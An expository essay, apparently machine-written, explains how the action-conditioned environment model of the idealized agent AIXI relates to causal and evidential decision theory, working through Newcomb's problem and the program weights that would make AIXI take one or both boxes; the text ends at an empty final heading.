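# Action-conditioned environment models and the causal decision theory implicit in AIXI

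## Agents, predictors and two ways to evaluate an action

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In most versions, the agent should maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the highest total. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree about which probabilities to use. CDT rates an action by the effects the agent expects it to have, while EDT rates it by what the agent should expect on learning that it takes the action. The two ratings agree in most everyday choices. They can differ when some fact about the world correlates with the choice without being an effect of it, for instance because somebody has already predicted the choice.

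The same split arises in artificial intelligence. Many AI agents use an action-conditioned environment model, which assigns probabilities to what the agent will perceive under each sequence of actions, but not to the actions themselves. The most general agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Whether AIXI is a causal decision theorist depends on exactly what it believes, though the fact that its model does not predict AIXI's own actions may suggest that it is one. Describing those beliefs requires some terms from both fields.

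### The loop of actions and percepts

In the standard picture, an agent and its environment take turns. At time step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a chess program, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might stay at zero until the game ends. The history is the alternating record of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history, including those that never occur. The goal is a policy with a large total reward, counted either up to a fixed last step or with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite.

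The agent usually does not know how its environment works, so a Bayesian agent starts with a weighted list of hypotheses, each of which gives the probabilities of percepts for any actions the agent might take. After each percept, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave the percept, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

An agent might start with equal weights on two hypotheses about a lever, that it pays out on 80% of pulls or that it pays out on 20%. After one payout, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent expects the next pull to pay out with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It plans with this weighted average as its model of the world. Trying an unfamiliar lever can be a good plan even when the immediate prospects are poor, because the result may improve every later choice.

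AIXI is the most general form of this scheme. Its hypotheses are all the environments, including their rewards, that a computer program could generate, and it initially gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones. It then plans to maximize expected total reward under the resulting mixture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, although other agents may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is not computable, although some algorithms approximate it. Because its hypotheses include only computable environments, none of them can contain AIXI itself, so it cannot consider the possibility that it is part of the world it acts on.

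*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) therefore describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. It repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

This dualistic picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or go. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that it often fails elsewhere, because a real agent is part of its environment and is computed by it. Other parts of the environment can then contain information about the agent that did not come from its actions. For example, a second machine may be running the same source code, or someone may have read the code and predicted what the agent will do.

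### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case for such situations, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this except which forecast the predictor made. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never, to the agent's knowledge, been wrong about the agent's choices, and it has often been right about other people in the same situation.

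| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which is ordinarily a decisive reason to take both boxes. Yet nearly everyone who takes both boxes ends up in the bottom right cell, and nearly everyone who takes one ends up in the top left.

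Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a problem is Newcomb-like when an inferior act correlates with a good state of the world that it does nothing to bring about. Such a problem doesn't need a science-fiction predictor. Employers guess whether employees are trustworthy, and spouses guess whether partners are faithful. These guesses are often much better than chance, though far from perfect.

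### The hidden state and the do-operator

To calculate anything, the agent needs a model in which its own action appears as one event among others. Everitt and colleagues use three variables for a single decision: the action a, the percept e that follows, and a hidden state s, meaning a fact which the agent cannot see and which may influence both. The joint probability splits into three factors:

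P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a|s) P(e|s,a)

In Newcomb's problem, the state s is "full" or "empty". P(s) is the agent's belief about the box before it considers its choice. P(e|s,a) is trivial, since the contents and the choice together fix the payout. The unusual factor is P(a|s), the probability of each choice given the contents of the box, because it reflects the predictor's skill. The state stands in for whatever the predictor detected about the agent, so this factor does not imply that a full box causes one-boxing.

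The formula also encodes a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Its arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e. The graph allows two ways of supposing that the agent takes action a.

One way to evaluate an action a is to condition on it. The agent keeps only the cases in which it takes a and revises its beliefs about everything else, including the hidden state s. Bayes' rule gives the revised belief about s as P(s|a) = P(a|s) P(s) / P(a).

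The other is to intervene. The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, represents an action that someone sets from outside. It deletes the factor for the action, P(a|s), and puts the chosen value of a wherever a appears in the remaining factors:

P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) P(e|s,a)

Nothing is left in this expression to connect the action with its causes, so the belief about s stays at P(s).

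*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary genetic lesion that makes people more likely to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Conditioning compares people who in fact smoke with people who don't, and the smokers will have more cancer even if smoking is harmless, because more of them have the lesion. Intervention compares a population in which everybody smokes with one in which nobody does. The lesion is equally common in both, so any difference in cancer rates is an effect of smoking.

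Applying the do-operator requires the causal graph as well as the joint probabilities. Suppose the "predictor" waits, watches the choice, and then fills the box through a trapdoor, occasionally making a mistake. Every joint probability could be the same as before. But the arrow would now run from the action to the contents, the factor P(s|a) would remain under intervention, and a causal decision theorist would take one box. CDT recommends two-boxing in the original problem because the model has the contents settled before the action.

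### The two formulas and their numbers

Write u(e) for the utility of a percept. The value of an action a under each theory is then:

EDT: Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(s|a) P(e|s,a)

CDT: Σₑ u(e) Σₛ P(s) P(e|s,a)

The evidential and causal formulas differ only in the weight they give the hidden state, which is P(s|a) in the evidential formula and P(s) in the causal one. The causal formula goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who separated the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot, and weighted the factors it cannot influence by their unconditional probabilities. The two theories therefore agree whenever P(s|a) equals P(s) for every state and action.

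EDT and CDT also need different inputs. EDT uses P(s|a), which is undefined unless the agent assigns its own action a probability above zero. CDT allows probabilities for actions but doesn't require them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected to EDT on these grounds, arguing that someone freely deciding whether to do something should not consult her beliefs about whether she will do it.

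Now give the predictor an error rate of 1%. Following Everitt and colleagues, let the box be full or empty with probability 0.5 each, let a full box go with one-boxing 99% of the time, and let an empty box go with two-boxing 99% of the time. Count a dollar as one unit of utility. By Bayes' rule,

P(full | one-box) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

and in the same way P(full | two-box) = 0.01. An EDT agent therefore values the options at

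- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For a CDT agent the probability that the box is full stays at 0.5 whatever it does, which gives

- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

(In their one-shot calculation, Everitt and colleagues mistakenly print 500,500 for the last figure.) So the EDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both.

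A CDT agent two-boxes under any prior, including the even one. If it thinks the box is full with probability x, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000x dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000 dollars, which is 1,000 dollars more for every x. The error rate doesn't change this difference, because it enters only through the factor that the intervention deletes. The agent still two-boxes if its utility isn't equal to dollars, as long as it prefers more money to less.

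EDT's choice does depend on the predictor's error rate, but surprisingly little. With error rate ε and an even prior, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − ε) and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000ε. One-boxing is worth more whenever ε is below 49.95%, the rate at which both options are worth 500,500. At a 10% error rate, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. At 49%, the values are 510,000 and 491,000.

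This is because the million-dollar prize is a thousand times the 1,000 dollars an agent gives up for certain by taking one box. An EDT agent therefore takes one box whenever that choice raises the probability of a full box by more than one in a thousand. The 49.95% figure depends on these payoffs and on an even prior. An agent already certain of what the box holds would learn nothing about it from its own choice, and would take both boxes under either theory.

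### The case for each theory

The main argument for CDT is that an action under the agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action does not affect. By the time the agent chooses, the million is already in the box or it isn't, and leaving 1,000 dollars behind does not put it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory distinguishes an action's efficacy from its auspiciousness: one-boxing is a sign of wealth, but a good decision should aim to bring wealth about.

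Defenders of EDT reply that if an action is more likely under some hidden states than others, taking it gives the agent information about the state, whether or not the action affects that state. They think the agent should not ignore this information. They add that one-boxers do better, averaging 990,000 dollars in the example above against 11,000 for two-boxers. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, since each one-boxer who found the million could have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes.

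Sjölander suspects that the dispute has lasted partly because writers on both sides say their theory performs better without defining good performance. That seems fair of the last exchange, where the evidentialist compares people who chose differently and mostly faced different boxes, while the causalist compares two choices in front of the same box.

### Why Savage's formula does not decide between them

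An older approach looks as if it might avoid the dispute. In the version that Everitt and colleagues attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e)

where Pₐ is a probability distribution over percepts, one for each action, which the agent already has. In a dualistic setting it is usually clear what Pₐ should be. For a chess program it is the program's forecast of the opponent's replies to a given move.

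However, if the model contains a hidden state that influences the action, there are two candidates for Pₐ. Setting Pₐ(e) to P(e|a) gives EDT, and setting it to P(e|do(a)) gives CDT. The formula takes Pₐ as an input, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

Savage's own equation, from his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, looks less neutral because it weights each state of the world by its unconditional probability P(s), whatever the action. If the states are "full" and "empty", it recommends two-boxing for any prior, which is why causal decision theorists have built on it. But the states can't be chosen freely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, a central axiom of Savage's theory is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts.

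Otherwise, a student deciding whether to study could reason that studying is wasted effort whether she will pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to hold the probability of passing fixed when studying would raise it. Savage's remedy is to describe the states differently, for example by how she would do in the exam with and without studying.

In the student's case the dependence is causal, and she should study according to both theories. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box depend on the choice probabilistically but not causally. Someone who requires only causal independence will apply Savage's equation unchanged and take both boxes. If probabilistic independence is required, "full" and "empty" are not admissible states, but one can use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formula instead, which makes the weights conditional on the act and drops the independence requirement.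 With a 1% error rate for the predictor and an even prior, the probability of finding the million after taking one box is 0.99 on Jeffrey's reading and 0.5 on the causal one. Either number can be used in the version of the formula with Pₐ.

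## Actions as inputs to the environment model

AIXI gets the distribution that Savage's formula requires for each action from an action-conditioned environment model. Actions enter this model only as inputs, so its predictions have the same form as the causal formula, with hypotheses about the environment in place of the hidden state.

### A function from actions to percept probabilities

An agent faces a box with a red button and a blue button. At each step it presses one of them, and the box pays out either one dollar or nothing. One hypothesis about the box is that red pays with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.2 on every press. This hypothesis is written ν₁, since the Greek letter ν (nu) usually denotes a hypothetical environment.

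The literature on AIXI writes such a hypothesis as a function

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

which is the probability that the environment returns the percepts e₁ to eₜ if it receives the actions a₁ to aₜ. The double bar separates random quantities from inputs. The percepts on its left have probabilities. The actions on its right do not, and the function has no value until someone supplies them. Under ν₁, the probability of two payouts from pressing red and then blue is ν₁(pay, pay ‖ red, blue) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

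Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, place two conditions on these functions. They must be chronological, so if two action sequences agree up to step t, the first t percepts have the same probabilities under both. The box can't pay out today because of a button that the agent will press tomorrow. They must also be semimeasures, which means that for every next action aₜ₊₁

Σₑₜ₊₁ ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

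The left side adds up the probabilities of all the ways the percepts could continue. For an ordinary probability distribution, this total would equal the right side. Here it may be smaller because the environments are computer programs, and a program may run forever without producing its next percept. The difference between the two sides is the probability that this happens.

A function that meets both conditions is a chronological semimeasure. AIXI's hypotheses are all the chronological semimeasures that are lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can approximate their values ever more closely from below.

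### Actions as indices

The probability of the next percept alone is a ratio. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the percept that follows it. Then

ν(e|h,a) = ν(percepts through e ‖ actions through a) / ν(percepts in h ‖ actions in h)

ν contains no P(a), so this only looks like an ordinary conditional probability P(e|a), which is P(a,e) divided by P(a). Hutter called these functions "conditional" semimeasures. Leike (2016) finds this name confusing and calls them "contextual" instead in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

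For a single press, the values of ν₁ are 0.9 and 0.1 for red and 0.2 and 0.8 for blue. They add up to 2, so ν₁ is not a joint distribution over buttons and payouts, whose values would add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter make the same point about AIXI's full model, which is not a semimeasure over whole histories because the semimeasure condition fails when summing over actions.

Getting a joint distribution from ν₁ requires a policy. If the agent presses red 70% of the time, the four combinations have probabilities 0.63, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.24, which add up to 1. The 70% comes from the policy, and ν₁ is equally compatible with any other figure.

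*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes treating actions as inputs as the normal practice in control theory and reinforcement learning, where the controller is a process outside the probabilistic model. Actions are then indices over a family of distributions rather than random variables. For example, pressing a red button selects a distribution with a 0.9 chance of a payout, and pressing a blue button selects one with a 0.2 chance. When practitioners say they condition on an action, they are making this kind of selection. The model assigns no probability to the selection, so no action can be surprising.

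### The universal mixture and AIXI's choice

The weighted average of all AIXI's hypotheses is the universal mixture, written with the Greek letter xi:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵥ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over all environments ν in the class, each with a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to at most 1. The standard choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

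Let m be the last step of the agent's life and rₜ the reward in percept eₜ. AIXI's action at step t is

aₜ = argmaxₐₜ Σₑₜ maxₐₜ₊₁ Σₑₜ₊₁ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) weighs one complete course of events, past and future. The past part is the same for every option, so it rescales all the totals equally and doesn't affect their order.
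- (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the reward the agent would still collect in that course of events.
- Each Σ averages over a percept the agent has not yet received.
- Each max picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in.
- The argmax at the front returns the best present action itself, where a max would return its value.

With discounting, the same expression has a weight on each reward and m goes to infinity.

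The maxima and sums alternate chronologically. Hutter explains in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that this order captures how each action and percept depends on the history before it. Putting all the maxima first would force the agent to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance, while putting all the sums first would let it choose actions based on percepts it had not yet received.

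Future actions appear in this formula only under a max. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) summarizes this by saying that AIXI "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them". AIXI assumes that at each later step it will take whichever action is best by the same calculation, so it doesn't need to estimate what it will do.

### How the weights change

AIXI's prediction for the next percept is again a ratio, this time of two values of ξ:

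ξ(e|h,a) = ξ(percepts through e ‖ actions through a) / ξ(percepts in h ‖ actions in h)

The numerator is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and each term splits into three factors: the prior weight w(ν), the probability ν(percepts in h ‖ actions in h) that the hypothesis gave to the past, and the probability ν(e|h,a) that it gives to the next percept. Dividing the first two by the denominator gives the hypothesis's current weight:

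w(ν|h) = w(ν) ν(percepts in h ‖ actions in h) / ξ(percepts in h ‖ actions in h)

The whole prediction is then

ξ(e|h,a) = Σᵥ w(ν|h) ν(e|h,a)

The candidate action a appears in ν(e|h,a) but not in w(ν|h), so AIXI uses the same weights whichever action it considers. This depends on the chronological condition, because without it the probability of past percepts could vary with the agent's next action.

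Once the agent has acted and received the percept e, the new weight is

w(ν|h,a,e) = w(ν|h) ν(e|h,a) / ξ(e|h,a)

A hypothesis's weight changes only according to the probability it gave the percept, rising if that probability was higher than the mixture's and falling if it was lower.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) models the environment as a deterministic program that takes the agent's actions as input and computes the agent's percepts. The original AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, shows that defining ξ over programs or over chronological semimeasures gives the same result up to a constant factor. Because these programs output percepts but not actions, only a percept can contradict a program's output and rule the program out.

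Past actions still matter as inputs. A payout is evidence for ν₁ if the agent pressed red, and might be evidence against it if the agent pressed blue. What has no effect is how likely the agent was to press red in the first place. (SCDT, the sequential version of CDT, differs here, since it does count past actions as evidence.)

AIXI may therefore never find out what its other options would have brought. Suppose another hypothesis agrees with ν₁about red but gives blue a 0.95 chance of producing a reward. As long as the agent presses only red, both hypotheses assign every percept the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. More generally, Leike proves that if the true environment is in the class, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the truth with probability one. There is no such guarantee for actions it does not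 take.

### The causal formula with hypotheses as states

Now suppose the agent has only two hypotheses about the box, ν₁ and a new one, ν₂, each with a weight of 0.5.

| | Red pays | Blue pays |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ν₂ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first mixture figure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, and the second is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6. Both use the same weights.

If the agent presses red and the box pays, the weight of ν₁ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. If the box doesn't pay, it falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125. In the first case red is the better second press, with a 0.75 chance of paying. In the second case the agent should switch to blue, which then has a 0.55 chance against 0.375 for red. An agent with exactly two presses therefore values starting with red at

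0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 1.27 dollars

Starting with blue is worth 1.02 dollars by the same method. The best sequence fixed in advance, red twice, is worth 1.20 dollars, so the ability to react to the first percept adds 7 cents.

The first-step predictions can now be set beside the one-shot causal formula:

CDT: P(e|do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) P(e|s,a)

AIXI: ξ(e|h,a) = Σᵥ w(ν|h) ν(e|h,a)

The two formulas have the same structure. The hypothesis ν replaces the hidden state s, and its current weight replaces the state's probability. Neither the weight nor the probability depends on the action a, whereas the evidential formula would use P(s|a) for the state's probability.

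Suppose that each hypothesis also covered the agent's behavior, and that the agent's builder knew how the box worked and gave the agent a leaning toward the better button. The agent presses red with probability 0.8 if ν₁ is true and 0.2 if ν₂ is true. An evidential agent would treat its choice of button as evidence about the box. Conditioning on red raises the weight of ν₁ to 0.8, so the predicted chance of a payout is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Conditioning on blue lowers the weight of ν₁ to 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. Intervening on the action removes the action probabilities from the calculation and returns the predicted chances to 0.6 for red and 0.4 for blue. AIXI makes the same predictions without an intervention because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to its actions.

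The difference persists after the action. If the agent presses red and the box pays, full conditioning gives ν₁ a probability of about 0.92, while the intervention gives 0.75, as does AIXI's update rule. Ortega and colleagues write out both posteriors, which differ only in the factor for the probability of the action.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reach the same correspondence from the other direction. They start with an agent whose hypotheses cover its own actions as well as its percepts, and observe that intervening on the actions during planning amounts to updating the hypotheses' weights using percepts alone. AIXI and the other agents they call decoupled always update this way. A decoupled agent's predictions therefore reflect only the causal influence that each hypothesis attributes to the agent's action.

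### What "implicit" means

AIXI contains no causal graph and no do-operator. In Everitt and colleagues' formalization, a CDT agent starts with a joint distribution that includes the factor P(a|s), and it needs a causal graph to identify this as the factor to delete. AIXI has no such factor, and its predictions are the same as those a CDT agent makes after deleting it.

The model's inputs and outputs make the action independent of which hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for percepts, while the weights on the hypotheses take only a history. AIXI has no probabilities that could represent either dependence or independence between its action and the true hypothesis, so it would be misleading to call this independence a belief. No amount of experience can therefore teach AIXI that its choices are evidence about which hypothesis is true.

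The same predictions can also be read evidentially. Wyeth and Hutter show that any chronological semimeasure can be turned into a semimeasure over whole histories by assigning probabilities to the actions, such as an equal chance for each. If every hypothesis gets the same action probabilities, conditioning on an action multiplies all the hypotheses' weights by the same number, which cancels when the weights are rescaled. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) with this joint distribution would therefore make exactly AIXI's predictions. One could describe AIXI as an EDT agent that is certain its choices are independent of how the world works. The causal description seems to me a more natural account of the mechanism, but the behavior is compatible with both.

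The form of the mixture also leaves open how each hypothesis relates actions to percepts. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a decoupled agent can always copy an evidential agent's behavior if it is given a single hypothesis that makes the evidential agent's predictions. For the box, this hypothesis would say that red pays with probability 0.78 and blue with probability 0.52. It is a valid chronological semimeasure, and an agent certain of it has no weights to shift. That agent treats the difference in probability as an effect of the button, while the evidential agent treats it partly as a sign of how the box works. The identity with the causal formula therefore guarantees only that actions do not change the weights. Whether AIXI takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem depends on how much weight each hypothesis has.

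### Choosing an action as choosing an environment

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same kind of model from axioms about preferences. They begin with an agent that cannot influence events and has to accept or reject contracts, each of which lists a gain or loss for every possible event. Their axioms are that

- the agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both;
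- a contract is acceptable exactly when its reverse, with gains and losses swapped, is rejectable;
- sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable;
- a contract that cannot lose money is acceptable, and one that is certain to lose money is not.

These axioms imply that the agent decides as if it had a probability for each event, accepting contracts with a positive expected value and rejecting those with a negative one. For example, if it accepts a contract that pays 3 dollars if it rains and costs 1 dollar otherwise, its probability of rain must be at least one in four.

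Sunehag and Hutter then allow the action to affect the event. They define a choice between two actions as a choice between two separate environments, each with its own contract. The theorem yields a separate set of probabilities for each environment, which they write as Pr(·|a₁) and Pr(·|a₂). The agent's preferences reveal what it expects from each environment, but the theorem yields no probability that the agent will take a₁, which is left for the agent to choose.

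They extend this to an agent that does not know its environment by treating each policy as a contract whose payoff depends on which environment is the true one. With two presses of the box, the policy "press red, then switch to blue if it doesn't pay" is worth 1.73 dollars if ν₁ is true and 0.81 if ν₂ is true. Pressing red twice is worth 1.80 and 0.60. If both environments have equal weight, the two policies average 1.27 and 1.20, as before. AIXI maximizes this kind of weighted average over its whole class of environments.

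This comparison weights the environments the same way for every policy. In Savage's terms, the environments are the states and the policies are the acts, so his requirement that states be independent of acts applies here too. Sunehag and Hutter's axioms therefore give a reason to assign probabilities to percepts for each action, but they don't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. Someone who thinks that adopting a policy can be evidence about the environment could accept the theorem and still object to treating the environment as independent of the policy.

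### When the dualistic assumption is accurate

Treating actions as inputs discards no information if the agent's choice carries no information about hidden facts beyond what the history already contains. In the hidden-state model, this means that P(a|s,h) is the same for every state s that is still possible given the history h. Conditioning on the action then does not change the probabilities of the states, so CDT and EDT agree.

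Chess, Go and video games usually meet this condition, and Leike thinks this is why the dualistic model is so common in AI research. A chess program computes its move from the position on the board. Its opponent may have a hidden plan, but that plan has affected the program only through moves already in the history, so the program's own next move provides no further evidence about the plan. Similarly, a video game responds to the player's button presses and has no access to how the player chooses them.

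Chess can fail the condition if the opponent has run a copy of the program at home and prepared a plan against it. The program's code is then a common cause of the plan and the program's upcoming moves. The program's choice of move could therefore be evidence about the plan, even though the rules are the same and the program still affects the game only through its moves.

Dualism also assumes that the agent will control its later actions. Wyeth discusses an example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. A robot that predicted its own actions could learn that it tends to misbehave in those rooms and stay out of them. Wyeth argues that AIXI would never learn this and would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

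## When a universal agent takes both boxes

A common view is that AIXI would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because its predictions have the same form as those of a CDT agent. The argument rests on two premises:

- The predictor filled the opaque box, or left it empty, before AIXI chose.
- All of AIXI's weight lies on programs in which the content of the box does not depend on AIXI's choice.

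Given these premises, in each program the opaque box pays the same amount whichever action AIXI takes, and the transparent box adds 1,000 dollars. Taking both boxes is therefore worth 1,000 dollars more in every program, and so in any weighted average of them.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) adds that the agent needs ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. But this timing does not guarantee the premise about weights, which concerns what AIXI believes. Even after the content of a box is settled, AIXI can give weight to programs in which that content depends on its choice.

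### Three programs for the opaque box

Suppose AIXI has enough experience to understand a description of the game and has just received one. It now chooses, and its next percept is the payout. Three kinds of program fit the game, and they predict these payouts in dollars:

| Program | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Matching | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

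A matching program computes the content from the action. This doesn't violate the chronological condition, which only forbids percepts from depending on later actions, because AIXI doesn't see the content before choosing. The first percept that reflects the content is the payout, which comes after the action.

A matching program could describe a trapdoor through which someone fills the box after the choice, describe a signal that travels back in time, or just list two payouts. These programs all make the same predictions, so AIXI distinguishes them only by length, giving shorter ones more weight.

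Philosophers have considered whether a person could reasonably hold a similar belief. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, McKay (2004) asked whether someone facing a perfectly accurate predictor has reason to think that their choice influences the prediction, which apparently came earlier. McKay decided that backward causation raises too many new problems and looked at the possibility of cheating instead. Schmidt (1998) argued that a highly accurate predictor is best viewed as a case of backward causation, although his scenario arguably involves no backward causation in the ordinary sense.

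None of the three programs fits the whole description of the game. In a full or an empty program, the content is settled in advance, but the predictor is wrong for one of the two actions. In a matching program, the predictor is right whatever AIXI does, but only because the content depends on the choice. A hidden state that influenced both the content and the action would allow the content to be settled in advance and the predictor to be right. AIXI's programs can't represent that state's influence on the action, because they don't output actions.

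### The threshold of one in a thousand

Let x, y and z be the total weights of the full, empty and matching programs after the description of the game, with x + y + z = 1. AIXI then values its options at

- one box: 1,000,000x + 1,000,000z
- both boxes: 1,001,000x + 1,000y + 1,000z = 1,000,000x + 1,000

If the matching programs have total weight z, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000z − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. In a single round, AIXI therefore takes both boxes exactly when z is below 0.001, and it is indifferent when z equals 0.001. With other prizes, the threshold is the small prize divided by the large one.

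If the full and empty programs have equal weight, the values are:

| Weight of matching programs | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 500,050 | 500,950 |
| 0.001 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 0.01 | 505,000 | 496,000 |

The weight of the full programs does not affect the choice. Suppose AIXI gives the empty programs a weight of 0.998 and the matching programs 0.002. One-boxing has an expected value of $2,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so AIXI takes one box even though it is 99.8% sure of getting nothing.

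A matching program might also allow for mistakes. If the content fails to match the action with probability ε, the threshold rises to 0.001/(1 − 2ε). This is 0.00102 for an error rate of 1%, 0.00125 for 10% and 0.05 for 49%.

An EDT agent has the same threshold of one in a thousand, but it can arrive at the higher probability of a full box by revising its beliefs about a hidden state. AIXI can arrive at it only through matching programs, so an AIXI that takes one box is reasoning like a causal decision theorist who believes in the trapdoor.

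### Which program is simpler

A weight of 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits of program length. If AIXI's percepts so far fit all three kinds of program equally well, the choice depends on whether the shortest matching program is more than about ten bits longer than its rivals. Program length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can easily add or remove more than ten bits. The definition of AIXI leaves the language open, so it does not by itself determine what AIXI does in a single round.

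Informal discussions of AIXI have nevertheless produced arguments about which kind of program should have more weight.

The argument for two-boxing is that by the time AIXI meets the predictor, its best programs will probably be detailed models of ordinary physics, in which money in a box stays there like any other object. A matching program would need an exception to that physics that lets AIXI's action determine what was already in the box. The exception looks even stranger if AIXI has watched the predictor succeed with other people, because ordinary physics can explain those successes and the exception would have to apply to AIXI alone. It would also have to connect the action to the box without affecting anything AIXI sees earlier.

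A predictor that computed AIXI would lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class, but a predictor could instead reason that AIXI gives matching programs very little weight and will therefore take both boxes. AIXI could follow the same reasoning and conclude that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. It would still take both boxes, because moving weight from programs in which the box is full to programs in which it is empty doesn't affect its choice.

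The argument for one-boxing is that a program doesn't have to compute events in the order they happen. It may leave the opaque box's content undetermined until it reads the action, as long as no earlier percept depends on that content, a technique programmers call lazy evaluation. For example, a program could treat the laws of physics and the predictor's accuracy as constraints, and wait until the payout is due to search for a course of events that satisfies them all. No signal has to travel back in time, and the additional code might take fewer than a hundred bits. Experience could make up for a penalty of that size, because a program gains one bit relative to another each time it correctly predicts an outcome to which the other assigns probability one half.

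Programs that never finish can also lead AIXI to take one box. A program could model the box as full from the start but run forever without producing another percept if AIXI takes both boxes. AIXI's formula counts no reward from a percept that never arrives, so taking one box yields more reward under this program.

For a first meeting with a predictor, the argument from physics seems stronger to me, because ten bits is very little code for writing an exception to a detailed physical model. But neither side has calculated the relevant program lengths, and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general. So the claim that AIXI two-boxes is a plausible conjecture about its weights, but it does not follow from the form of the model.

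### Why a transparent box is different

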